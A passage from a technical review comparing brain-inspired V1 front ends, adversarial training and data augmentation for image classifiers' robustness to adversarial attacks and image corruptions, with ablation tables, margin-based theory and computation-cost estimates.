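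The most useful later evidence on the full ImageNet is Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, which compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. Networks adversarially trained with a small L2 budget scored about 41 to 42% on ImageNet-C and kept 73 to 76% clean accuracy. With a large budget, the corruption score dropped to about 35%. Gavrikov and Keuper averaged over 19 corruption types, so their scores are not directly comparable with VOneResNet50's 40.0% or EVResNet50's 41.9%. Still, the front ends' wide lead over the 4/255 network might nearly disappear against a network trained with a small budget, a baseline that is also missing from the attack tests.

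The choice of budget also helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary L∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, particularly on fog and contrast, and notes that two previous studies found improvements on smaller datasets. Kireev and colleagues point out that researchers who found no benefit had often used public networks without adjusting the training budget. Even a tuned budget helped much less on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10, so the dataset matters too.

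### Training made for corruptions

Some data augmentation methods protect against corruptions better than brain-inspired defenses or adversarial training. In Dapello's comparison, the network trained on noise and stylized images had a mean accuracy of 52.6%, more than 12 points above VOneResNet50. VOneResNet50 did better only on pixelation and JPEG compression. PRIME, a later augmentation method, gave a plain ResNet-50 the same mean accuracy in Piper's tests.

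Noise training has an advantage on the three noise types because the test images are corrupted in a similar way to the training images. But the noise-trained network also leads on the other 12 types, where it averages 50.6%, compared with 41.7% for VOneResNet50 and 35.3% for the adversarially trained network.

Kireev and colleagues also found that two augmentation methods beat adversarial training on both CIFAR-10-C and corrupted ImageNet-100 images. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each image, reached 88.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 59.3% on ImageNet-100 when they added a penalty for inconsistent predictions. Adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images gave 85.0% and 55.2%, though this method again trains on a type of corruption that is in the test.

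Dapello and colleagues found that training on noise and stylized images gave virtually no improvement in white-box robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation across their 48 networks between accuracy under a PGD attack at half a grey level and performance on most other benchmarks. Machiraju and colleagues suggest that their models' robustness to small attacks correlates with their corruption scores, but four models are too few to establish this.

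### The mix of corruption types

ImageNet-C gives every corruption type the same weight. It contains three kinds of noise and one kind of fog because its designers chose that list, and a different list could change the ranking. The table below averages Dapello's scores over different selections:

| Types in the average | ResNet-50 | VOneResNet50 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 38.8% | 40.0% | 32.3% |
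| Without fog and contrast | 38.4% | 41.7% | 35.8% |
| Without the three noise types | 41.7% | 41.7% | 35.3% |
| Glass blur, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG only | 43.3% | 52.2% | 49.4% |

With noise corruptions excluded, VOneResNet50 and plain ResNet-50 perform equally well. On the four corruption types in the last row, chosen because adversarial training handles them well, the adversarially trained network beats the plain one by six points. A system that receives heavily compressed images might face a similar mix. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a related split, with L∞-trained networks doing better on high-frequency data (fine detail) and worse on low-frequency data.

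VOneResNet50 outperforms adversarial training in every selection in the table, so that lead does not depend on one unusual corruption, although its lead over an undefended ResNet-50 does. For a camera that often works in fog, the undefended network would be the better choice by 13.5 points.

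## Why the gain fades at larger budgets while corruption robustness can remain

At an attack budget of 4/255, VOneNet and EVNet classify almost no images correctly, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 still classifies more than a quarter correctly. On corrupted photographs, VOneNet and EVNet are more accurate than the ResNet-50. This is possible because an attacker exploits a network's sensitivity to its input far more efficiently than a random disturbance does. A simplified model of a classifier quantifies this difference, and experiments that remove one component at a time show that the two kinds of robustness depend on different parts of the front end.

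### How a front end shifts the robustness curve

For a given image x, let the margin m be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is right as long as the margin is positive. Let g be the gradient of the margin, a list of d numbers that give its sensitivity to each input value. For small perturbations δ, the margin changes almost linearly:

> margin at x + δ ≈ m + g · δ

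The most damaging L∞ perturbation moves every input value by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. The total loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, written ‖g‖₁, so the attack succeeds once

> ε = m / ‖g‖₁

The corresponding thresholds are m/‖g‖₂ for an L2 attack and m divided by the largest single entry of g for an L1 attack.

Suppose a defense divides every entry of g by k and leaves the margin alone. All three thresholds then grow by a factor of k on every image. At any budget ε, the defended network has the accuracy that the original network had at ε/k. On a chart with a logarithmic budget axis, the whole robustness curve moves to the right without changing shape. (Multiplying all class scores by a constant has no such effect, because it changes the margin and the gradient together.)

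Piper and colleagues' published scores allow a test of this idea because the budgets rise in fourfold steps. If a front end divides the gradient by four, its accuracy at each budget should match plain ResNet-50's accuracy at the next smaller budget.

| Budget for ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VOneResNet50 at four times the budget | EVResNet50 at four times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 1/1020 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
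| L2 0.15 | 37.2% | 42.3% | 48.0% |
| L1 40 | 33.6% | 37.3% | 44.5% |
| L∞ 1/255 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| L2 0.6 | 1.8% | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| L1 160 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 6.0% |

VOneResNet50 does slightly better than a fourfold shift predicts in every row, and EVResNet50 does better still. This agrees with Dapello and colleagues' estimate that VOneResNet50 withstands perturbations roughly four times as large. However, the gradient explanation is inferred from accuracy scores, and neither team reports margins or gradient sizes.

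A shift of this kind produces a large gain only where the original curve is steep. Under L∞ attack, VOneResNet50 leads plain ResNet-50 by 39 points at 1/1020, 30 points at 1/255 and 1 point at 4/255. The gain can disappear at 4/255 even if the front end works the same way there, because most images have thresholds below that budget even after a fourfold increase. Plain ResNet-50 is already below 29% at 1/1020, so a front end would have to shift the curve by a factor of more than 16 to match the adversarially trained network's 29% at 4/255.

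Adversarial training can produce a larger shift because its objective contains the budget. In the same linear approximation, the worst loss within an L∞ budget is

> L + ε · ‖∇L‖₁

Training to reduce this quantity penalizes the gradient's size, and a larger ε makes the penalty heavier. The penalty applies to the one measure of gradient size that matters for L∞ attacks. This fits the earlier finding that most of the adversarially trained network's lead at large budgets came from the norm it was trained on. VOneNet's shift, by contrast, is similar in all three norms.

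Real networks are not linear over distances as large as 4/255. If they were, a single attack step of size ε would do as much damage as 64 smaller steps, but it does much less. The linear model therefore describes how the curves relate better than it describes exactly what happens inside the network.

### Worst case and average case

Random noise affects the same margin in a different way. If each input value receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, some of the changes raise the margin and others lower it, so most of the effect cancels. An attacker chooses the signs so that nothing cancels. If the entries of g roughly follow a bell curve, the two effects compare as follows:

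> random noise: typical change = σ · ‖g‖₂
>
> L∞ attack: change = ε · ‖g‖₁ ≈ ε · √(2d/π) · ‖g‖₂

A 224-by-224 colour image has d = 150,528 input values, so the factor √(2d/π) is about 310. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, is plainly visible, but it typically changes the margin no more than an attack with a budget of one twelfth of a grey level.

The attack scores allow a rough check on the factor of 310, which in the linear model is the ratio of L2 to L∞ budgets that do the same damage. Plain ResNet-50 scores 23.4% at an L∞ budget of 1/1020, which is between its scores at L2 budgets of 0.15 and 0.6, so the true ratio should be between about 150 and 610.

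If an attacker can just push an image over the boundary at 1/255, an attack at 4/255 changes the margin by four times the amount needed. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically uses up only 8% of the margin. A defense can therefore fail completely at the standard attack budget and still tolerate noise well. The exact percentage is doubtful, because noise this strong takes the image well outside the region where the linear approximation is reliable.

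Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, made the connection between noise and attacks more precise. For a linear classifier that misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies of an image, the L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

> distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 gives a distance of 0.23 to the nearest error. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 5.5 away from the original, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noisy images used to measure the error rate.

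To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues estimated the noise level at which each test image reached a 1% error rate, then ran PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the linear prediction. For two images they examined in detail, the formula predicted distances of 0.081 and 0.246, and PGD found errors at 0.159 and 0.189. These results suggest that adversarial examples are about as close as the formula predicts from a network's errors in random noise.

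Of the networks that Ford and colleagues tested, the adversarially trained one departed most from the linear prediction. Its nearest errors were farther away than its performance in noise implied. Training on noisy images had more effect on how much noise a network could tolerate, while adversarial training had more effect on the distance to the nearest error.

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for any classifier. When μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies of an image must lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem does not limit the distance from the clean image to its nearest error, which is what an attack on that image measures.

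Training can improve robustness to corruptions much more than robustness to adversarial attacks. The ResNet-50 trained on noise and stylized images is more than twice as accurate as plain ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, but its average accuracy under the six small-budget attacks is 17.3%, less than one percentage point above the plain network's.

The theory fits fog and reduced contrast even less well. They change many pixels together in a structured way, so their effect depends on how that structure aligns with g. A network could have a small gradient and still depend on the information that fog removes.

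### What noise can guarantee

Since VOneNet and EVNet both rely on noise, it is useful to know how much robustness noise alone could provide. Randomized smoothing, the voting method that Shah and Raj used to test R-Blur, gives an exact answer for noise added to the input. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) defines the smoothed version g_s of a classifier f as follows:

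> g_s(x) = the class k with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = k

If the winning class has probability p, no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the result:

> R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This has the same form as the distance for a linear classifier, with p in place of 1 − μ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the guarantee is tight, and used it to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet against every perturbation with an L2 size below 0.5.

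Suppose σ is 0.5, half the pixel range, and 90% of noisy copies receive the same class. The guaranteed radius is then 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. An L∞ perturbation of 4/255 can have an L2 size of about 6.1 on a 224-by-224 image, nearly ten times the guaranteed radius.

Greater agreement between the noisy copies doesn't close the gap. Even if the network assigned all of 100,000 copies to the same class, a test at 99.9% confidence would guarantee a radius of only about 1.9. Stronger noise could extend the radius to 6.1 at 90% agreement, but σ would have to be about 4.7. That is almost five times the pixel range and would leave hardly any of the image for the network to classify.

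The smallest budget in the V1 tests, an L∞ perturbation of 1/1020, has an L2 size of at most 0.38, well within the example's radius of 0.64. At 1/255 the maximum is 1.5, which would require almost complete agreement at the same noise level. Noise can therefore cover about the same budgets at which V1 front ends do well.

*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes the radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so a network may be robust well beyond it. But the bound is tight, which means the noisy votes alone cannot support a larger guarantee. Any robustness at 4/255 must come from another property of the network, such as one it learned through adversarial training.

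The certificate also doesn't carry over directly to VOneNet, which adds its noise after the Gabor filters. A certificate for VOneNet would need a limit on how much a change in the pixels can alter the filter responses. Even with such a limit, the standard theorem applies only when the noise stays the same, and VOneNet's noise has a variance equal to the filter response, so an attacker who changes the response also changes the noise.

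VOneNet and EVNet also normally classify an image from a single noisy pass, while the certificate covers a vote over many passes. Piper and colleagues tried averaging EVNet's outputs over several passes and found small gains on clean and corrupted images. They didn't attack the averaged network, because every attack step already needs several passes and the combined computation would have been impractical.

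### The parts that resist attacks and the parts that resist corruptions

Dapello and colleagues tested which components of VOneNet matter by removing or changing one at a time and retraining the network on ImageNet each time. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with accuracy under attack averaged over the six small budgets.

| Change to VOneResNet50 | Attacks | Corruptions | Clean |
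|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No fine-detail filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No coarse-detail filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Uniform filter settings | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Noise provides most of the protection against attacks but slightly reduces average accuracy on corruptions. Simple cells matter more for corruptions than for attacks, and complex cells matter only for attacks. Averaging over both kinds of test, as VOneNet's developers did for their main measure, hides these opposite effects.

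Without noise, VOneResNet50 correctly classifies 20.5% of images on average under attack, only four percentage points more than plain ResNet-50. At a budget of 1/255, it correctly classifies about 1%. The V1 filters and cells on their own barely shift the accuracy curve.

Noise is not enough by itself either. When Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise after the first block of a plain ResNet-50, which lacks the V1 features, it improved less than half as much as VOneNet did, averaged over attacks and corruptions.

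Much of the noise's effect comes from training. Dapello and colleagues trained a VOneNet with noise, then switched the noise off during the attack and classification. More than half of the gain in robustness remained, so noisy gradients during the attack cannot explain all of it. A plausible explanation is that the later layers learn to rely less on changes as small as the noise, because they receive a different noisy version of the responses each time. That would reduce the gradient relative to the margin, as the curve-shift model requires.

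The same experiment explains VOneNet's poor results on fog and contrast. Removing the noise raises accuracy by 12.0 points on fog and 10.0 on contrast, bringing both within 1.5 points of plain ResNet-50. Both corruptions weaken the edges in an image and therefore the filters' responses. When the noise variance equals the response, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the square root of the response, so a response at a quarter of its usual strength has half the usual ratio. This mechanism is an inference, but it fits the scores. The noise helps on other corruptions, adding 5.5 points on glass blur and 4.0 each on pixelation and JPEG compression.

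When Dapello and colleagues increased the number of filters from 64 to 1,024, accuracy on clean and corrupted images improved, but the versions with 64 and 128 filters were the most robust to attack. They chose 512 as a compromise.

EVNet's ablations point the same way. Piper and colleagues trained two copies of each variant and attacked them at the same six small budgets:

| Network | Attacks | L∞ 1/255 | Corruptions |
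|---|---|---|---|
| VOneResNet50 | 50.5% | 30.4% | 40.4% |
| EVResNet50 | 53.8% | 38.8% | 41.9% |
| EVResNet50, no subcortical noise | 48.5% | 28.2% | 41.9% |
| EVResNet50, no V1 stage | 51.8% | 34.3% | 42.7% |
| EVResNet50, no light adaptation | 55.1% | 42.1% | 40.4% |

In the variant without subcortical noise, Piper and colleagues strengthened the noise in the V1 stage to compensate, so the comparison mainly tests where the noise enters. Moving all the noise to the V1 stage lowers EVNet's accuracy under attack by 5.3 points, to below VOneNet's, but doesn't change its mean accuracy on corruptions. EVNet's advantage over VOneNet against attacks therefore depends on having some noise before the V1 filters. Its advantage on corruptions doesn't depend on that noise and probably comes from how the subcortical stage filters the image.

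Removing the V1 stage lowers performance under attack by two points, while removing light adaptation raises it by 1.3. Each change has the opposite effect on corruption robustness. With only two training runs per variant, differences of about a point are uncertain, but the loss from moving the noise is much larger than the variation between runs.

In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) left out the noise to isolate the effect of the filters. They built two V1 front ends for an 18-layer ResNet, drawing the filter settings for one from measurements of primate V1 and for the other uniformly from the same range. They trained four copies of each on Tiny ImageNet, which has 64-pixel images in 200 classes, and tested them on 15 types of corruption.

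| Network | Clean | Mean, 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 57.7% | 22.1% |
| Uniform filter settings | 55.7% | 21.8% |
| V1-matched filter settings | 56.6% | 23.9% |

The V1-matched filters improve accuracy on corruptions by 1.7 points over the plain network, while the uniform filters slightly reduce it. This small gain shows that filters can help with corruptions without noise. The matched network is also 1.2 points more accurate than the plain one on fog, which supports the conclusion that noise causes VOneNet's fog problem on ImageNet.

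The difference probably comes from how filter size and stripe width are combined. Very small filters with very fine stripes are rare in primate V1, but a uniform draw produces many of them. They respond strongly, so they have a large influence on later layers. The word "necessary" in the title is too strong for a comparison of two sets of filters on one small dataset. Barbulescu and colleagues ran no attacks, so their result applies only to corruptions. In VOneNet's own ablation, uniform settings lowered accuracy on corruptions by 1.1 points and did not clearly change average accuracy under attack.

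### Coarse and fine detail

Another explanation is the scale of detail a network uses. An image is a sum of striped patterns of different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual changes in light, while high frequencies carry fine texture and much of the pixel noise.

Machiraju and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks depend heavily on low frequencies. This would help them with noise but hurt them when fog or low contrast affects the coarse structure of the image. They cite a 2019 Fourier analysis by Yin, Lopes and colleagues that linked over-reliance on low frequencies to poor performance on fog and low contrast. They propose that brain-inspired models use a mix of low and middle frequencies, and that this mix makes them robust to both small attacks and corruptions.

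The evidence comes from images with the fine detail filtered out. Adversarially trained networks did best when only the lowest frequencies were present. As the filter let more detail through, the brain-inspired models gained most from the middle frequencies, and the plain networks gained more than the others from the highest. This shows that the networks use different information, but not that the difference causes their robustness. The account also has to explain why only the feedback model performed excellently on fog and contrast.

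VOneNet's ablations test the frequency explanation more directly because they deliberately change the available frequencies. Dapello and colleagues removed every filter with more than two stripe cycles per degree, or about 16 cycles across the image, which forced the network to rely on coarser detail. Accuracy rose by about 7 points on each type of noise and by 11.5 on glass blur, but fell by 9.5 on fog and 4.4 on contrast. The frequency explanation predicts these changes for corruptions.

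Removing the fine filters lowered accuracy under attack by 3.8 points. If reliance on coarse detail protected against attacks, accuracy should have risen. Most of the loss probably reflects lower clean accuracy, since the network kept about 71% of its clean accuracy under attack both before and after the change.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in a conference poster, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge in Neurally Aligned Models*. They studied networks aligned to recordings from successive stages of the human visual system. Alignment with later stages made the networks rely less on high frequencies and more on low frequencies and on the "human channel", a narrow band of middle frequencies that people use to recognize objects.

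Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the same preferences without brain data. They filtered the training images for some networks, and for others they added noise that suppressed selected frequency bands to a controlled degree. Neither preference improved adversarial robustness in any condition they tried. They conclude that the preferences may be a by-product of whatever makes the aligned networks robust.

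The poster's abstract gives no accuracy figures or attack budgets, so a small effect remains possible. Still, an experiment that imposes a frequency preference is better evidence about its effects than a comparison of networks that happen to differ in it. This experiment and VOneNet's ablation together make frequency a poor explanation for robustness to attacks, although it still explains the pattern across corruptions well.

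Reliance on shape, which researchers often associate with low frequencies, doesn't explain robustness to attacks either. Piper and colleagues measured how often a network classified images by shape when shape and texture conflicted, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Removing EVNet's colour-sensitive pathway raised this share from 48.9% to 77.8%, but accuracy under attack fell from 53.8% to 46.7%, in proportion to the drop in clean accuracy.

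## What each defense costs in clean accuracy and computation

Almost every defense described so far lowers accuracy on unaltered images, adds computation, or does both. V1 front ends appear to lower accuracy less and add less computation than adversarial training, but their developers compared them with a network trained to resist changes of four grey levels. Training to resist changes of one grey level lowers accuracy far less. The front ends also add computation each time a network classifies an image, while adversarial training adds it only during training.

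### Where V1 front ends lose accuracy

In tests by Dapello and colleagues, VOneResNet50's accuracy on clean images was 3.9 percentage points below plain ResNet-50's, and the adversarially trained network's was 13.2 points below it.

The noise that protects the front ends against attacks also causes much of their loss in clean accuracy. Removing it from the original VOneResNet50 restores two thirds of the lost accuracy. In EVNet, moving the subcortical noise to the V1 stage raises clean accuracy from 70.5% to 72.6%, almost the level of VOneNet.

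Piper and colleagues' VOneResNet50 is 1.2 points more accurate than the original, which may be partly because its noise is weaker relative to the signal. They count spikes over 50 milliseconds instead of 25, which roughly doubles the average response, from 0.324 to 0.655 spikes. The noise's standard deviation grows only with the square root of the response, so the noise shrinks by about 30% relative to the signal. The size of this effect on accuracy is uncertain because they also changed the filters and the training schedule. The new schedule alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since plain ResNet-50 did not improve with it.

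Smaller networks lose more clean accuracy when EVNet's front end is added. ResNet-50 loses 5.0 percentage points, EfficientNet-B0 loses 6.7 (from 68.1% to 61.4%) and the shallow CORnet-Z loses 8.5 (from 53.2% to 44.7%). Piper and colleagues suggest that EfficientNet-B0's design is closely tuned to ordinary ImageNet input and that CORnet-Z has too little redundancy to adapt.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy more in smaller networks. In a public collection of ImageNet models from 2020, training at 4/255 lowers it by 17.3 points for ResNet-18, 11.9 for ResNet-50 and 8.6 for a ResNet-50 with doubled internal width.

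### Adversarial training at one grey level

The same collection supplies the baseline missing from the V1 papers. It includes ResNet-50s adversarially trained at five L∞ budgets. The table lists these alongside the V1 front ends in order of clean accuracy. The last column compares each network with the plain ResNet-50 from its own source, except for the adversarially trained network from the V1 papers, which is compared with Dapello's baseline of 75.6%.

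| Network | Clean accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0 |
| Adversarially trained at 0.5/255 | 73.7% | 2.1 |
| VOneResNet50, 2025 version | 72.9% | 2.5 |
| Adversarially trained at 1/255 | 72.1% | 3.7 |
| VOneResNet50, original | 71.7% | 3.9 |
| EVResNet50 | 70.4% | 5.0 |
| Adversarially trained at 2/255 | 69.1% | 6.7 |
| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 63.9% | 11.9 |
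| Adversarially trained network in the V1 papers (4/255) | 62.4% | 13.2 |
| Adversarially trained at 8/255 | 54.5% | 21.3 |

VOneResNet50 has about the same clean accuracy as a network adversarially trained at 1/255, so the two are a fair match. Comparing them removes the 9-point advantage in clean accuracy that VOneResNet50 had in the original comparison. EVResNet50's clean accuracy falls between those of the networks trained at 1/255 and 2/255.

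Adversarial training with L2 perturbations gives a similar match. It lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points at a budget of 0.05, 2.6 points at 0.5 and 5.4 points at 1. The 0.5 budget is close to the L2 attack budget of 0.6 at which VOneResNet50 keeps 44.3% accuracy.

The published table for these models lists only clean accuracy, so their robust accuracy at 1/255 has to be estimated. The RobustBench leaderboard lists a similar network trained for 4/255, whose accuracy falls from 62.6% on clean images to 29.2% at 4/255. If its accuracy fell evenly over that range, it would score about 54% at 1/255, and a network trained for 1/255 should do at least as well. By comparison, VOneResNet50 scores about 30% at 1/255 and EVResNet50 scores 38.8%.

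The network trained at 4/255 keeps 47% of its clean accuracy under attacks of that strength. If the network trained at 1/255 kept the same share under attacks at 1/255, its accuracy would be 34%, above VOneResNet50 and below EVResNet50. The true share is probably higher, because an attack at 1/255 is much weaker than one at 4/255. In Shah and Raj's tests, a smaller network trained at about 2/255 kept 71% of its clean accuracy, averaged over attacks at and around that strength. Adversarial training at 1/255 therefore probably beats both front ends at their best L∞ budget without reducing clean accuracy more than they do.

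A direct test would take little computation because the models are public. Attacking one model with 64 steps on 5,000 images takes 320,000 gradient computations, about a quarter as many as one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

A loss of accuracy on ImageNet does not always carry over to other tasks. When experimenters froze the features of the public ResNet-50s and trained only a new last layer on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the plain network reached 78.2% and the network adversarially trained at 4/255 reached 93.4%. When they retrained every layer, the scores were 97.1% and 97.9%. But on Birdsnap, a dataset of 500 bird species, frozen features from a network adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3 scored 37.1%, 11 points below those from the plain network. A user who plans to retrain the network would therefore need to measure the loss of accuracy on the new task.

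### The cost of attacking during training

A common rule says that adversarial training with K attack steps costs K + 1 times as much as ordinary training. This is somewhat too high. A forward pass through a network costs about one unit of computation. A backward pass costs about two, one to send the gradient towards the image and one to compute the gradients of the weights. Ordinary training needs all three units. An attack step changes the image but not the weights, so it needs only two:

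> cost relative to ordinary training ≈ (2K + 3) / 3

| Attack steps (K) | K + 1 rule | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.7 |

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for training with a 10-step attack, which is common practice on CIFAR-10, at nine times that of ordinary training. Their own recipe also computes a loss on the unaltered images to balance clean and robust accuracy. Adding three units for this loss brings the estimate to 8.7 times, close to their figure.

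The public networks adversarially trained with small perturbation budgets used three attack steps, each with a step size of two thirds of the budget. They trained for 90 epochs (passes through the dataset), the same number as the plain networks. These settings imply that the network matching VOneResNet50's clean accuracy took about three times the computation of ordinary training.

Two variants need even less computation. One, "free" adversarial training, computes the gradients for the weights and the image in the same backward pass. It repeats each batch several times in a row, updating the weights and the perturbation together, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the dataset, so the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training. However, the perturbation develops while the network is changing, so early repeats train on weak attacks, and too many repeats leave too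 few passes through the data.

"Fast" adversarial training creates each attack with one large step from a random starting point, and takes about 1.7 times as much computation as ordinary training. Its main failure is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to PGD partway through training. Accuracy on the one-step attack stays high, so the trainer has to run a stronger attack on separate images to notice. Stopping when PGD accuracy drops avoids the worst result but can end training too early.

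Training for corruptions takes less computation than adversarial training. Piper and colleagues used the augmentation method PRIME to train an already trained ResNet-50 for another 50 epochs, which doubled its training. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 76.0%, but PRIME protects much less against attacks than adversarial training does.

### The computation in a V1 front end

VOneNet needs no adversarial images or special training procedure, but its front end adds computation because it is much larger than the layer it replaces. Dapello and colleagues' claim that VOneNet achieves its gains "with no additional training overhead" is therefore fair only if it refers to the training procedure, not to computation.

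The size of the front end follows from its design. Each Gabor filter covers 25 × 25 = 625 pixels of one colour channel and produces responses at 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions. The 256 simple cells need one filter each, and the 256 complex cells need two:

> simple cells: 256 × 625 × 3,136 ≈ 0.5 billion multiply-adds
>
> complex cells: 2 × 256 × 625 × 3,136 ≈ 1.0 billion multiply-adds

The small trained layer that compresses the 512 maps to 64 adds about 0.1 billion multiply-adds per image, roughly the number saved by removing ResNet-50's original first convolution. The front end therefore adds about 1.5 billion to ResNet-50's 4.1 billion, or about 37% more computation when the model is in use.

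The percentage increase in computation is smaller during training. The filters are fixed and come first in the network, so training needs no backward pass through them. They add 1.5 billion multiply-adds to the roughly 12.3 billion in an ordinary training step, an increase of 12%.

These are estimates of the necessary arithmetic, and running times may differ. A standard convolution routine that stores each filter with all three colour channels, two of them filled with zeros, would do three times as much arithmetic. The front end would then more than double the computation needed to classify an image and add about 37% to the computation for training. It also draws a random number for each of its 1.6 million responses, and a count of multiply-adds does not include the time this takes.

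Published reports don't show how much the front end adds to training time. VOneNet's developers trained for 70 epochs on one or two graphics processors but didn't report how long that took. Piper and colleagues give a single figure for all their models, roughly three days on A40 graphics processors.

Using fewer filters is an easy way to reduce computation, which grows in proportion to their number. A version with 64 channels would need about 0.2 billion multiply-adds. It would lose some accuracy on clean and corrupted images, but no robustness to attack.

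EVNet's subcortical stage has only four channels, but it works at the image's full resolution and uses large filters. Its contrast normalization averages over windows of 43 × 43 pixels in the three colour-sensitive channels and 69 × 69 in the fourth. Computing these averages directly takes about 0.5 billion multiply-adds. Because the windows are Gaussian, a program can filter the rows first and then the columns, which reduces the total to about 20 million.

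Contrast normalization adds almost nothing to the final scores, but Piper and colleagues found that it helps stabilize training. Without it, small bright regions on dark backgrounds produced very large responses, and the team had to change how the light-adaptation stage computes its average.

### Paying once or for every image

Adversarial training adds computation only during training, so an adversarially trained ResNet-50 runs as fast as a plain one. A V1 front end adds computation every time the network classifies an image, so which defense takes less computation overall depends on how many images the network will classify.

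Training on ImageNet for 90 epochs presents about 115 million images. Adversarial training with three attack steps adds 24.6 billion multiply-adds per image, or 2.8 × 10¹⁸ in total. The V1 front end adds only 0.17 × 10¹⁸ during training, but it also adds 1.5 billion for every image classified after training. The two defenses' added computation becomes equal after about 1.8 billion classified images, which would take a camera classifying 30 frames a second a little under two years. If the front end does three times the necessary work, the totals become equal after roughly 500 million images.

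The front end would save computation for a laboratory that trains many networks and seldom uses them, while adversarial training would save it for a company that runs one network on millions of devices. The front end also needs no search for a training budget, and its parameters come from published measurements. Tuning EVNet did involve an automated search with 640 trials for each pathway, but each trial only simulated how subcortical cells respond to striped patterns and didn't train a network.

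Other brain-inspired defenses add more to each classification than V1 front ends do:

| Defense | Added cost for each image | Added cost before use |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal sampling | Five passes instead of one | Resampling the training images |
| R-Blur | Five passes, and a gaze model to choose the fixation points | Noise and blur on the training images |
| Feedback (CNN-F) | One backward and one forward pass for every round | The same repeated passes during training |
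| Mouse V1 data | None | Recordings from animals, a model of their responses, and a second loss |

With two rounds of feedback, CNN-F makes three forward passes and two generative passes, so it needs about five times as much computation per image as the same network without feedback. R-Blur with five fixations has a similar overhead. Both increases are much larger than the 37% added by a V1 front end. R-Blur can use fewer fixations, but the extra ones contributed substantially to its robustness.

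Like adversarial training, neural-data regularization does not slow the finished network, but it requires thousands of recorded responses and an animal laboratory. Piper and colleagues note that existing biological data, such as the measurements behind EVNet, may reduce the need for new animal experiments.

### Testing a noisy network

Noise also increases the computation needed to evaluate a defense. Piper's attack used 12 budgets, 5,000 images, 64 steps and 10 averaged gradients per step, for a total of 38.4 million gradient computations for each trained copy of a noisy network. An attack must also compute gradients back through the filters to the pixels, which ordinary training does not require. The 12 attacks on one VOneResNet50 therefore take about half as much computation as its 50 epochs of training. The same tests on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 use one gradient per step, or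 3.84 million in total. Because the network is also smaller, they take about a fourteenth as much computation as the attacks on VOneResNet50.

The computation that attacks require limits how thoroughly these defenses have been tested. VOneNet's developers used PGD although they considered other attacks more effective under L2 and L1 limits, partly because those attacks can take thousands of iterations per image. They ran their strongest attack settings on only 500 images. Piper's team did not attack the version of EVNet that averages several passes because it would have taken too much computation.

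### How much robustness more computation buys

Spending more on adversarial training can raise robust accuracy, but the returns diminish quickly. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million artificial images, which they produced with image generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

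> L = A/N^p + B·(1 + FID)^s / D^q + E·(1 + FID)^t

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. FID measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, with 0 meaning no difference. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third depends on neither, so it sets a limit that only better images can change.

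The fit also indicates how to divide additional computation between network size and training images. With good artificial images, the best use of ten times the computation is to make the network about 3.6 times as large and train it on about 2.7 times as many images. With the poorest images, more of the increase should go to the network, because additional bad data helps less. By choosing sizes this way, Bartoldson and colleagues surpassed the previous best robust accuracy with 20% less training computation and a network that needed 70% less computation to run.

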